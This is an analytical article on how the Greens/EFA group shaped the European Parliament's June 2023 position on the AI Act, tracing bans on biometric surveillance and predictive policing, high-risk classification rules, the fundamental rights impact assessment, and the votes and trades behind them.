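# The Greens/EFA group and the European Parliament's June 2023 position on the AI Act

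## How the Greens took part in writing Parliament's position

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. On 14 June 2023, the European Parliament decided which changes it wanted to the Commission's text. These amendments were its position for negotiations with the member states' governments in the Council. Parliament and the Council adopted the final law in 2024.

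The Greens/EFA group, which worked on the position, joins the Green parties with the European Free Alliance, a family of regionalist parties. In the 2019–2024 term it also included the members from the Pirate parties. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a page on the final vote of March 2024, lists 72 of the 705 members as belonging to the group, about a tenth. The group held neither of the two posts that led the file, but on the day of the June vote it said that several of the main safeguards were in the text thanks to its work. That claim needs some checking, because other groups wanted some of the same things and most of the bargaining happened in private.

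### What the Commission had proposed

The Commission sorted AI systems by risk. It wanted to ban a few practices and allow high-risk systems onto the market only if they met requirements on matters such as risk management, data and oversight. It would require only transparency for certain other systems and impose no requirements on the rest. The two members who led work on the proposal accepted this scheme in the European Parliament's draft report (2022).

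Most of the later argument was about which uses of AI the law should ban or treat as high-risk. Annex III of the Commission's proposal listed high-risk uses, such as software that serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Any system with a listed use automatically counted as high-risk, as the Brussels news site Euractiv explained in *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament could therefore make the law stricter by adding bans, adding uses to Annex III, or requiring more of the companies and authorities that build and use high-risk systems. The Commission had also written its proposal a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, and what to do about the general models behind such chatbots became a separate dispute.

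### The procedure and the Greens' posts

Parliament gave the file to two committees, Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), which deliberated and voted jointly under Rule 58 of Parliament's rules of procedure. Brando Benifei, an Italian from the centre-left S&D group, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group, drafted the report and led the negotiations as co-rapporteurs. They took up the post on 1 December 2021, more than seven months after the proposal had reached Parliament. These dates are from the European Parliament's *Verslag over het voorstel voor een verordening van het Europees Parlement* (2023), the Dutch edition of the report that the committees sent to plenary.

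A group without a rapporteur appoints shadow rapporteurs, who negotiate on its behalf. In outline, the co-rapporteurs publish a draft report, which is a list of amendments to the Commission's text, and other members table their own amendments. The co-rapporteurs and the shadows then go through the articles and try to agree on compromise amendments, each a single text that replaces the competing amendments on the same article. The committees vote on the outcome, and then the whole Parliament votes in plenary. After that, Parliament, the Council and the Commission can start the trilogue, their closed negotiation on the final law.

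The Greens' shadow rapporteurs were Kim van Sparrentak, from the Netherlands, in IMCO and Sergey Lagodinsky, from Germany, in LIBE. According to *Sergey Lagodinsky*, a profile by the Heinrich Böll Stiftung, the foundation affiliated with the German Greens, the two negotiated the Act together for the group. Any influence the Greens had on the text came mostly through them.

The group also held other committee roles. Anna Cavazzini, a German Green, chaired IMCO, though a chair runs the meetings and has no special right to write the text. Marcel Kolaja, a Czech Pirate, drafted the opinion of the culture and education committee. Five committees gave opinions on the Act, and three of them (culture, industry and legal affairs) were associated committees, which have a larger say than committees giving ordinary opinions. Members of the EPP, the centre-right group and the largest in Parliament, drafted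 the industry and legal affairs opinions. In the transport committee, the Finnish Green Alviina Alametsä was the group's shadow for the opinion. Parltrack's *Activities of Alviina ALAMETSÄ related to 2021/0106(COD)*, an entry in a database of Parliament's work, lists 348 amendments under her name. Members often sign amendments together, so this figure measures effort better than influence.

The public part of the negotiations is thinly documented. On 26 October 2022 the two committees met to consider compromise amendments, with Cavazzini and the LIBE chair, Juan Fernando López Aguilar of S&D, presiding. The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2022) show that the meeting lasted 46 minutes and that eight members spoke, including van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky, but do not record what any of them said.

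### From the draft report to the deal of April 2023

The draft published on 20 April 2022 was formally the work of Benifei, a member of S&D, and Tudorache, a member of Renew. They included only the points on which they "could easily agree", as they wrote in the explanatory statement, but the draft still ran to 161 pages. They added predictive policing to the bans and proposed new high-risk uses, including systems that parties or candidates use to influence votes, systems for the triage of patients, and systems that decide who is eligible for health or life insurance. Public authorities would have to register the high-risk systems they use, and a new chapter would provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system infringed.

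The committees discussed the Tudorache-Benifei report on 11 May 2022. The Brussels news service Agence Europe reported in *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’* that several S&D members announced they would table amendments to ban biometric recognition in public spaces, and that Benifei said he would ask for an impact study that took better account of vulnerable people. Axel Voss and Deirdre Clune of the EPP urged caution. Voss worried about hindering the development of AI, and Clune wanted to revisit definitions that industry and academics had found complicated.

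The committees debated some 3,000 amendments on 30 June 2022, Agence Europe reported, and took until the following spring to turn them into one text. At one stage the committees planned to vote on 26 April 2023 and the plenary on 31 May. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote* attributed part of the difficulty to how fast the technology was changing. Some members wanted a separate law for general-purpose AI, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation*.

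The groups reached a package deal on 27 April 2023. A Parliament official told Euractiv that all groups would have to support the compromise "without the possibility of tabling alternative amendments". The EPP got a partial exception. It promised not to table any amendment whose defeat would threaten its support for the whole file, but it could still try to change the ban on after-the-fact biometric identification, meaning the recognition of people in recordings.

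Euractiv also reported that negotiators had floated a ban on AI tools for the general monitoring of people's communications, which the EPP opposed. The others dropped the idea, and in exchange the EPP had to accept that the biometric ban would cover recordings as well as live use, with an exception for serious crimes, subject to a judge's prior approval. Trades like this make credit hard to assign, because the finished compromise looks the same whether a group got its wording in by arguing well or by giving way on something else. Joining the package also constrained the Greens, since a vote for the text was then a vote for all of it, including the parts they had argued against.

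### The votes in committee and plenary

IMCO and LIBE voted on 11 May 2023. Counted by group, the names in the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) give this result:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP (centre-right) | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| S&D (centre-left) | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Renew (liberal) | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| Greens/EFA | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| ID (far right) | 4 | 0 | 5 |
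| ECR (conservative) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The Left | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| No group | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 83 | 7 | 12 |

All eleven Greens voted in favour, including Van Sparrentak, Cavazzini and Kolaja. Lagodinsky, who was only a substitute member of LIBE, is not listed among them. No member of The Left, the group most likely to share the Greens' complaints about surveillance, voted for the text, although a deal was supposed to commit every group.

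The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act*, and Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council* give a different total, with 84 in favour. The committees' report to plenary gives 83, as the roll call does. None of these documents explains the difference. Most likely the press release used the count from the meeting and the committees' staff corrected it afterwards. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), dated the following day, says 83 members voted in favour "in the end". The figure of 83 is safer because the roll call names the member who cast each vote.

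The table also shows that the Greens could do little with their votes alone. Without their eleven votes, the text would still have passed by 72 to 7. If they had voted with only S&D and The Left, the three groups would have had 40 of the 102 votes. For a majority, they needed Renew, the EPP or many abstentions. Renew was the more likely partner, and its 17 members would have brought the total to 57.

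The deal then weakened before the plenary. Members had until 7 June to table amendments, and the groups were still divided over remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance by features such as the face, according to Agence Europe's *Political groups divided on remote biometric identification ahead of European Parliament vote*. The EPP tabled amendments that would have let the police use it live, which went beyond the exception for recordings that Euractiv had described. *Biometric surveillance ban upheld as EU Parliament adopts AI Act*, published in The European Conservative, a magazine with a clear political leaning, reported that the agreement against new amendments had broken down. The list of votes in HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) fits that account. The plenary held 28 votes on amendments and separate passages before voting on the text as a whole. Ten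 concerned Article 5, the article on bans, but others concerned the Act's scope, definitions and rules on data, so members reopened more than the subject the EPP had reserved.

Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported no changes to the text that the committees had adopted. The plenary approved it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the entry in the European Parliament's database of legislative files. The entry does not break down the vote by group, but the text would still have passed easily if every Green member had voted against it. After the vote, Tudorache asked the plenary to send the file back to the committees for negotiations, and it agreed, according to the minutes in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). This kept Parliament's first reading open, so the negotiators could still change the text. The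 first trilogue began that evening, Agence Europe reported.

### The group's claims of 14 June, and how to test them

On the day of the plenary vote, Greens/EFA published the press release *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023). Its broadest claim, made in the opening paragraph, was that the finished law would protect the environment and fundamental rights "thanks to the Greens/EFA Group". This was premature because the trilogue was still hours away. The group repeated the claim two days later in its *Debriefing of the June 2023 plenary session* (2023).

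The two shadow rapporteurs were more specific. Van Sparrentak credited the group's efforts with "key environmental provisions": better monitoring of the environmental impact of AI systems, design requirements and reporting obligations. Lagodinsky said "we have succeeded" in adding several obligations, and named the fundamental rights impact assessment, a check, made before a high-risk system is used, of how it may affect people's rights. He then listed bans on biometric mass surveillance, on AI that recognises emotions, gender or sexual orientation, and on predictive policing. He said none of these had been in the Commission's proposal and called them all "a big win for our group".

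These claims differ in strength. The group said that it had made a difference on the environment and on rights assessments. Its "win" on the bans could mean only that it got what it wanted, which is easier to defend. The remark about the Commission is too sweeping in one respect, since the proposal already restricted live biometric identification by the police in public spaces. On rules for models like ChatGPT, van Sparrentak credited Parliament as a whole rather than the Greens in particular.

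One of three tests for claims about the Greens' influence is who tabled an idea first. The Commission's proposal, the draft report of April 2022, the committee opinions and the amendments of June 2022 all have dates and authors, so a measure already in the draft report cannot have begun with a Green amendment to it. But being first does not prove influence, because a group may table an idea that Parliament might have adopted anyway, or one that outside campaigners had pressed on several groups at once.

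Press reports from the time also indicate who asked for particular measures. Journalists had less reason than the parties to overstate anyone's role, though they depended on what negotiators chose to tell them. Euractiv's account of the April deal attributed one request to the Greens, a high-risk label for AI in critical infrastructure that poses a severe environmental risk. It credited centre-left members with the high-risk label for the recommender systems of very large platforms. Agence Europe reported that S&D had asked for fundamental rights to count in the high-risk classification.

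The last test is which other groups supported the measure, when they began to support it, and how much persuading they needed. With a tenth of the seats, the Greens could not get anything into the text alone. If S&D and Renew had wanted a measure from the start, it would probably have passed without the Greens. The Greens have a much stronger claim to credit for measures they were asking for while the larger groups were indifferent or opposed.

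## The bans on AI practices

The Greens' influence on Parliament's position is hardest to isolate in the bans, because S&D and much of Renew wanted most of the same ones. The Commission's version of Article 5 banned subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by the police in public spaces. Parliament rewrote all four bans and added five.

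### What Parliament changed in Article 5

The European Parliament (2024) printed the Commission's text and its own side by side in the EU's Official Journal. On the practices that members argued about most, the two compare like this:

| Practice | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Live ("real-time") biometric identification in public spaces | Ban on police use, with three exceptions | Ban on use by anyone, no exceptions |
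| Biometric identification in recordings ("post") | No ban | Ban, except for a targeted search over a specific serious crime that has already happened, with a judge's prior approval |
| Biometric categorisation | No ban | Ban on sorting people by sensitive or protected characteristics, except in approved therapy with consent |
| Predictive policing | No ban | Ban on assessing or predicting offences from profiling, personality, location or past crimes |
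| Emotion recognition | No ban | Ban in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education |
| Scraping of facial images | No ban | Ban on untargeted collection from the internet or CCTV for facial recognition databases |
| Social scoring | Ban for public authorities | Ban for everyone |

The Commission's three exceptions for live identification covered searching for victims of crime (including missing children), preventing a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, and pursuing suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. A court or an independent authority had to approve each use, though in an emergency the police could start before requesting approval. Each member state could decide whether to allow any of this. Parliament deleted all these provisions, along with the words "for the purpose of law enforcement", so the ban would have applied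 to a supermarket or a football club as well as to the police. An airport gate that compares a traveller's face with one passport photo would have stayed legal, because Parliament excluded verification from the definition.

Several of the other bans were narrower than their names suggest. The emotion recognition ban did not cover shops or advertising. The predictive policing ban covered assessments of people, so it arguably did not apply to software that uses past burglaries to forecast where new ones will happen, without profiling anyone. However, Parliament extended that ban from crimes to administrative offences, a change Euractiv traced to the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which authorities relying on a flawed algorithm wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Social scoring stayed legal unless the score led to treatment that was out of proportion to the person's behaviour or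 unrelated to the setting the data came from. A bank that refused a loan because the applicant had missed earlier repayments would not have broken the rule.

### Who asked for the bans first

The main bans had all been proposed before the Greens tabled their amendments to the AI Act. In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities recommended banning emotion recognition outside healthcare, biometric categorisation and the automated recognition of people in public spaces. In October 2021 Parliament called for a permanent ban on automated recognition in public spaces, in a non-binding resolution on police use of AI drafted by Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian member of S&D. The co-rapporteurs proposed a ban on predictive policing two months before the Greens tabled their amendments.

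By June 2022, members of several groups were asking for the same bans. Parltrack's *Activities of Samira RAFAELA related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 70 amendments by Rafaela, a Dutch member of Renew, including one to ban live identification without exceptions. Another would have banned predictive policing in words very close to those Parliament adopted a year later. Both texts more or less moved the Commission's own description of predictive policing from the list of high-risk uses to the list of banned ones, so the resemblance doesn't show that Rafaela wrote the ban.

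The Greens have a stronger claim to credit for the ban on emotion recognition, which was not in the draft report. Parltrack's *Activities of Marcel KOLAJA related to 2021/0106(COD)* shows that Kolaja, who drafted the culture committee's opinion, proposed a general ban with exceptions for health and research. He argued that the technology relies on a supposed universal link between facial expressions and feelings and does not account for cultural differences. Parliament adopted a ban for four areas, including education, which his committee covered. He also wanted to ban software that monitors minors for cheating during tests, but Parliament only classified exam monitoring as high-risk.

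Kolaja wanted to ban biometric identification in recordings as well as in live use. He wrote that stored footage would amount to a "surveillance time machine" for tracking where people had been and whom they had met. Alexandra Geese, a German Green, went further in some respects. Her amendments of 13 June 2022, in Parltrack's *297 Amendments of Alexandra GEESE related to 2021/0106(COD)*, would have counted offices, factories, online games and other virtual spaces as public spaces. Parliament kept the definition limited to physical places.

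Geese and Kolaja both used the term "biometrics-based data", meaning data about a person's body or behaviour that need not reveal who the person is. Parliament put almost the same term into its definitions of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. The wording matters because a system can guess someone's mood from their voice without identifying them, and under the Commission's definition its maker could have argued that the rules did not apply. This is a small point, but the Green amendments of 2022 and Parliament's 2023 text clearly match on it.

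Renew's position mattered more for the outcome than any of these drafts. The group backed a ban on biometric surveillance in September 2022, which gave its supporters a majority in the two lead committees. The Greens had worked for that alliance. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate who led the group's campaign against biometric mass surveillance, published the record of a cross-group event where Benifei, van Sparrentak, Lagodinsky and two Renew members, Svenja Hahn and Karen Melchior, spoke. One speaker there said that Renew members now agreed on the need for a ban. It is impossible to tell from the outside how much the Greens influenced Renew's position.

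### The April trade and the committee vote

In the deal of April 2023, the EPP accepted limits on identification from recordings after the other groups dropped a ban on scanning private messages. Rafaela had proposed such a ban the year before, and her version also covered measures that would weaken end-to-end encryption. The ban would have conflicted with a Commission proposal of May 2022 to let authorities order messaging services to look for child abuse material. Dropping it was a real loss for the Pirates, who were campaigning against the Commission's proposal.

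The EPP must have got its exception for recordings in late April, as Euractiv reported. Agence Europe reported in May that the text the committees adopted on 11 May already contained the exception, though its later article, *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying*, placed the compromise after that vote.

The committees voted on the biometric ban separately, and the two published counts disagree. Agence Europe reported 58 in favour, 10 against and 36 abstentions. The European Pirates' press release *AI Act: Lead committees to ban facial surveillance in Europe* (2023) gave 57:36:10, which in the usual order means 57 in favour, 36 against and 10 abstentions. The Pirates' count is almost certainly correct, and Agence Europe probably swapped its last two figures. There is no official list of how each member voted on the ban, because the committees' roll call covers only the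 final vote that day. But that roll call lists exactly 57 members from S&D, Renew, the Greens and The Left, which all supported the ban. It also lists 29 from the EPP, which was openly fighting the ban, so only ten votes against is hard to believe.

### The EPP's amendments in plenary

The EPP tried again in June. Its amendment would have let the police use live identification to search for missing people, prevent a terrorist attack, and detect criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant, according to *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*, a Euronews report by Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso. These were roughly the Commission's three exceptions. Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch EPP member, defended them on that ground in the debate of 13 June, calling the Commission's proposal "very balanced", as Agence Europe reported. His French colleague Geoffroy Didier accused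 the other groups of putting ideology before the safety of children and the fight against terrorism.

The opponents disputed that the technology would make anyone safer. In the same debate, recorded in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), Benifei said that the cameras had no proven security benefit, while the risks of abuse, discrimination and error were proven, especially for women, children and people who are not white. Breyer, in a statement of 7 June, put the rate of false alarms as high as 99%. He gave no source, but even fairly accurate software can produce that rate. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, ten of them are wanted, and the system wrongly flags one passer-by in a hundred. The police then get about 1,000 false alarms and at most ten correct ones.

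That alone would not settle the matter, because officers can check an alarm before they act on it. Breyer made an argument that is harder to answer in *Historic vote* (2023). He wrote that a camera looking for one person has to scan everyone who passes, and because courts always have many people on their wanted lists, the exceptions would in effect remove the ban. A supporter of the EPP's text could reply that a judge can limit the time and place of each search, and the Commission's proposal did require such limits. Whether they would work depends on how readily judges approve requests, and neither side offered evidence on that.

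The groups also disagreed about whether the EPP was entitled to table the amendments. Biometric Update's *Everyone has an opinion about AI policies and regulations* summarised Euractiv's reporting on the dispute. An unnamed Parliament official said that the groups had agreed on "no group amendments" and that the EPP had exploited the leeway it had on biometrics. An EPP representative called this fake news and said that the leeway included the right to table exactly such amendments. The EPP was within its rights if the leeway covered remote identification in general, as Biometric Update's summary has it, but not if it covered only recordings, as Euractiv had described it in April. Agence Europe noted surprise in Parliament, which suggests that the other groups had understood the leeway in the narrower sense.

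Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso reported that on 14 June the plenary backed the ban on live identification without exceptions by 335 votes to 235. It also rejected, by 327 to 233, an EPP recital (a passage that explains a law's purpose) stating that the benefits could outweigh the risks in extraordinary circumstances. "It's better to respect pacts," Benifei said afterwards. If all 72 Greens had stayed away, the ban would still have had at least 263 votes, enough to pass, and it would also have passed in committee without their eleven members.

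### The amendment on behavioural surveillance

Breyer wanted Parliament to go further than the deal. Breyer, Daly and colleagues (2023), in *Amendment 1*, proposed to ban AI systems that detect, monitor or analyse people's behaviour at a distance in publicly accessible spaces. A ban on facial recognition would not cover such systems, because they can work without recognising anyone, for example by alerting the police to a person who loiters or runs. Breyer said France and Hamburg were about to introduce the technology. The written justification was that it reports innocent people, discriminates, and teaches everyone to behave alike, and it cited Parliament's earlier call for such a ban in its resolution on the police.

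The amendment had 62 signatories, from groups including S&D, Renew, The Left and the Greens. They signed as individual members, which let them get around a promise that groups would not table amendments. Kolaja and Geese signed, but van Sparrentak, Lagodinsky and Cavazzini did not. The two shadow rapporteurs had negotiated the package and may well have felt bound by it.

The amendment failed by 277 votes to 306, with 38 abstentions, according to Patrick Breyer. It would have passed if fifteen opponents had switched sides. HowTheyVote.eu shows that the plenary voted on it together with an identical amendment, so this was the only vote on the idea. The ban on live identification won 335 votes the same day, so a good part of that majority must have been unwilling to go this far. Most of those who held back were probably in Renew, since very few of its members had signed the amendment. This is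 the clearest case of a ban that prominent Greens wanted and the larger groups did not, and it shows how little the group could do without Renew's support.

### How far the group's claims hold

Lagodinsky said that none of his bans had been in the Commission's proposal. This is true of predictive policing, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, which the Commission had covered with high-risk or transparency rules. But the Commission had already proposed a ban on biometric surveillance, with three exceptions. Parliament removed the exceptions, extended the ban to private users and limited searches of recordings.

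The group's other claim, that members had voted to "fully ban" biometric mass surveillance in public spaces, is accurate only for live identification. The police could still search recordings with a judge's approval, and Parliament had just declined to ban the automated analysis of behaviour. Tudorache was more precise when he told reporters that the text still allowed remote identification after a serious crime.

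The bans also did not protect everyone equally. *Historic vote in the European Parliament*, a reaction from the digital rights organisation Access Now, welcomed the full ban on live identification but criticised the lack of bans on AI used against migrants. Rafaela had asked for several of these bans in 2022, including bans on lie detectors at borders and on forecasts used to stop people from crossing. The European Conservative reported that members had banned AI for border security, but only the ban on emotion recognition mentioned border management.

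### The final law and the ban added in 2026

Parliament's negotiators gave up much of this in the December 2023 deal with the Council. The final Act bans live identification only for law enforcement and brings back three exceptions much like the Commission's, though a suspect's offence must now carry a maximum sentence of at least four years instead of three. The EPP lost the June vote but got most of what it had asked for, because the member states wanted the same exceptions. Identification from recordings became a high-risk use that requires authorisation instead of a banned practice.

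The ban on predictive policing now covers only crimes, and only assessments based solely on profiling or personality. Emotion recognition is illegal at work and in education, except for medical and safety reasons, but the police and border authorities may use it. The ban on biometric categorisation lists race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life and sexual orientation, but not gender, which Lagodinsky had named in June 2023. The bans on scraping facial images and on social scoring by private companies are almost unchanged.

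Greens/EFA (2024) nonetheless welcomed the Act as "a significant step" when Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024. Its members did not all vote the same way; Alametsä, for example, voted in favour (HowTheyVote.eu). The argument for voting yes was that the Act still banned several previously legal practices and contained other safeguards the group had fought for. Breyer had made the argument against in June 2023, warning that exceptions for the police would effectively cancel the ban on facial surveillance and that governments could even use the exceptions as "instruction manuals" for new surveillance laws.

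Two years later the EU reopened the Act with a package that also delayed the high-risk rules. It added a ban on AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* (2026), a summary by an Irish law firm. Parliament approved the package on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Greens and The Left welcomed the new ban on "nudification" apps but said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and had no need to reopen the Act, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reported. Van Sparrentak had again negotiated for the Greens, so the group has some claim to credit for the ban, although the package that contained it would not have existed if the EU had followed the group's advice.

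## The rules for high-risk systems

The bans would not have affected most companies, but Annex III covers everyday uses of AI such as hiring, credit scoring and assessing students. Parliament lengthened this list of high-risk uses, but it also let a company argue that its system was harmless and should be exempt from the rules even though its use was listed. The Greens had asked for a longer list without that exemption.

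### The "significant risk" condition

The Commission's rule automatically classified any system with a listed use as high-risk, without requiring anyone to show that the particular system was dangerous. Parliament added a second condition to Article 6, requiring that the system also pose a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

The European Parliament defined risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Whether a risk was significant depended on its combined severity, intensity, probability and duration, and on whether it could affect an individual, many people or a particular group. The definition set no threshold, so a company and an authority could agree on all the facts and still disagree on whether a risk was significant. Parliament wanted the Commission to settle such cases in guidelines six months before the law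 entered into force. That deadline could hardly have bound the Commission, because the law would not yet have had any effect.

The provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, first assessed whether the system posed a significant risk. If it thought the system did not, it had to send a notification explaining why to the national supervisory authority, or to a new EU AI Office if the system was meant for more than one country. The authority had three months to object. If it did not, the provider could treat the system as exempt, though authorities could still act later against a dangerous product. A provider could start selling before the three months were over, but it risked a fine if it had classified the system wrongly.

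Suppose a company sells software that ranks job candidates based on their applications. The Commission's proposal treated this software as high-risk because Annex III lists the screening and filtering of applications. The company would have to manage risks, check the training data, document how the software worked and make human oversight possible. Under Parliament's text, it could first argue to the authority that recruiters read every application anyway and that the ranking only saves them time. The authority might object that people at the bottom of a ranking rarely get an interview, and that a biased ranking would repeatedly hurt the same group. The company would then have much the same duties as under the Commission's proposal, but if the authority missed the deadline to object, the company could sell the software without them.

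Access Now and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that companies could exempt themselves this way. The three-month review did not fully address this objection, because an understaffed authority could let a notification through by doing nothing. Article 6 also did not require anyone to publish the notifications, so a rejected applicant might never learn that the company had claimed an exemption.

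The argument for the condition is that Annex III describes uses so broadly that it also covers trivial software. A program that only finds a free slot for a job interview is arguably "used for recruitment", but it can do little harm. The Commission itself had written in a recital, reproduced in Parltrack's *Activities of Sergey LAGODINSKY related to 2021/0106(COD)*, that high-risk systems should be limited to those with a "significant harmful impact". This is a good reason to exempt trivial tools, but a weaker one for letting companies apply such an open-ended test to their own products. Parliament could have listed the harmless tasks instead, as the final Act does.

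The Greens' amendments of June 2022 would have kept the Commission's automatic rule and extended it. A system would have been high-risk if Annex III listed it, if its uses were undetermined, or if the provider's own assessment found a high risk. The Commission would have reviewed the list every year and could have removed uses that had become safe. A public body would therefore have granted any exemptions, and each would have applied to a whole category of systems.

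Marc Angel, a Luxembourg member of S&D, also wanted every Annex III use to remain high-risk, according to Parltrack. Pressure for the condition therefore most likely came from Renew and the EPP. The Greens, S&D and The Left did not have the votes in committee to stop it, and the Greens accepted it as part of the April 2023 package.

### What Parliament added to Annex III

The Greens did get one change to the new condition, according to Euractiv: for critical infrastructure, a significant risk to the environment would also be enough. For example, a fault in software that controls the water level behind a hydroelectric dam could ruin a river without injuring anyone. Under Parliament's general condition, the provider could have argued that the risk to people was too small to count, but the Greens' addition also covered the risk to the river.

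The Commission's proposal had made safety components in the electricity supply high-risk automatically, so the Greens had restored only part of the coverage that the new condition removed. Their test also covered only safety components, which Parliament defined as parts that serve a safety function or whose failure endangers people. Angel had proposed adding environmental damage to that definition, but Parliament did not adopt the change.

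The European Parliament's summary of the June vote lists eight additions to Annex III, and the adopted text contains a few more. The main ones, with the environmental test, have these origins and outcomes:

| Addition | Who had asked for it | In the 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental test for critical infrastructure | Greens | Dropped |
| Deciding what level of education suits a person | Greens, in similar words | Kept |
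| Monitoring students during exams | S&D; the Greens wanted a ban | Kept |
| Eligibility for health and life insurance | Co-rapporteurs' draft | Kept, for risk assessment and pricing |
| Influencing elections or voters | Co-rapporteurs' draft | Kept |
| Identifying people in border management | Greens, in similar words | Kept, except for checks of travel documents |
| Forecasting migration and border crossings | Greens, in almost the same words | Dropped |
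| Recommender systems of the largest social media platforms | S&D; the Greens wanted all platforms | Dropped |

In Lagodinsky's amendment, the Greens had asked for the high-risk rules to cover systems that help to cast or count votes. Parliament instead adopted the co-rapporteurs' idea of covering systems that influence how people vote. It left out tools that voters never encounter, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics.

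Lagodinsky also wanted to cover the recommender systems of every online platform, including the ranking of search results. The version that centre-left members obtained covered only recommendations of user-generated content on social media platforms that the EU had designated as very large.

The Greens' best claim to influence concerns migration. Lagodinsky's amendment on forecasting covered "the forecasting or prediction of trends related to migration, movement and border crossings", and Parliament's wording differs by little more than a comma and a plural. His item on border surveillance is nearly as close to Parliament's text. Angel and Rafaela had both wanted to ban the use of such forecasts against migrants, so the high-risk label was a fallback for them.

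The Greens may not have written these items, even though the wording matches. Angel's and Lagodinsky's amendments contain an identical passage on AI systems that could seriously affect a child's development. The two groups probably copied it from the same outside proposal, and the migration items may have a similar history. Parliament did not adopt the passage on children.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

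The Commission had placed most of the high-risk duties on providers. But a provider cannot know everything about how its customers will use a system, and the same ranking software may do more harm in a benefits office than in a small firm. Parliament therefore added Article 29a, which required the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assess the effect on people's rights. This requirement applied to public bodies and private companies, for every high-risk use in Annex III except critical infrastructure. Deployers did not have to assess systems that the significant-risk condition excluded from the high-risk category.

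An employer that bought the ranking software would have had to do the assessment before first using it. It would have had to describe the software's purpose, where and for how long the software would be used, and which groups of people it would affect. The employer would also have had to check that this use was legal and set out the foreseeable effects on fundamental rights, the particular risks to marginalised or vulnerable people, and any harm to the environment. It would have needed a detailed plan for reducing the harms, and arrangements for human oversight, complaints and redress. If it could not produce such a plan, it would have had to refrain from using the software and tell the provider and the national authority.

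The deployer also had to notify the authority and, as far as possible, involve representatives of the people affected, such as equality bodies and trade unions, who had six weeks to respond. Small and medium-sized firms could skip this consultation. Public authorities and certain companies had to publish a summary of the results. A deployer could reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases, but had to do a new one if circumstances changed and the old one no longer held.

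Lagodinsky's claim that "we have succeeded" has some basis, since the Greens had proposed such an assessment a year earlier. Parltrack lists the proposal among Geese's amendments as Article 9a. But Angel's amendment from the same month is closer to what Parliament adopted. It has the same article number, title and six-week consultation as the adopted text, and nearly the same rule on what to do when no plan can be found. Benifei had called for an impact study before either amendment.

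Two parts of the adopted article appear in Geese's version but not in Angel's. One is the item on oversight, complaints and redress, which Parliament adopted word for word. The other required deployers to combine the assessment with any they already owed under data protection law. The lettering of the adopted list also jumps from (h) to (j), the letter of the oversight item in Geese's draft. The negotiators apparently started from S&D's text and added parts of the Greens'.

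Geese's amendment would have required providers to assess their systems too, and every deployer to publish its assessment and repeat it regularly. Deployers would also have had to examine whether using the system was necessary and proportionate. Parliament adopted none of these requirements.

Lagodinsky's claim is fair if "we" means the Greens together with S&D. S&D had more than twice as many committee votes as the Greens, one of the two co-rapporteurs and a complete draft of its own, so Parliament would probably have adopted some assessment without the Greens. The Greens made the assessment somewhat more thorough.

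### The 2024 Act and the delay

The final Act still allows exemptions for systems on the high-risk list, but with tighter criteria. Under Article 6, an Annex III system is exempt if it poses no significant risk because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already completed, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human judgement, or only prepares for an assessment. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The interview scheduler is therefore probably exempt, while software that ranks candidates by evaluating their personal characteristics is not.

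A provider claiming an exemption also no longer has to notify an authority and wait for objections. Instead, it documents its reasoning, enters the system in a public EU database and shows the documents to an authority on request. This makes exemptions more visible than under Parliament's text, but no authority has to check them in advance. Access Now and EDRi's objection that companies classify their own systems therefore still applies, although they now have less room to argue for an exemption.

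The rights assessment, now Article 27, became much narrower. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses ranking software does not have to do one. Deployers must report the results to an authority, but the article no longer requires them to consult anyone or to consider the environment. It also drops the explicit duty not to use a system when no plan can be found.

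In the Greens/EFA press release of March 2024, Lagodinsky accurately described the result as mandatory assessments "for certain AI deployers". He was less careful when he said that AI for migration purposes "is deemed high-risk", because migration forecasting was no longer on the list. Neither he nor van Sparrentak mentioned the exemptions in Article 6.

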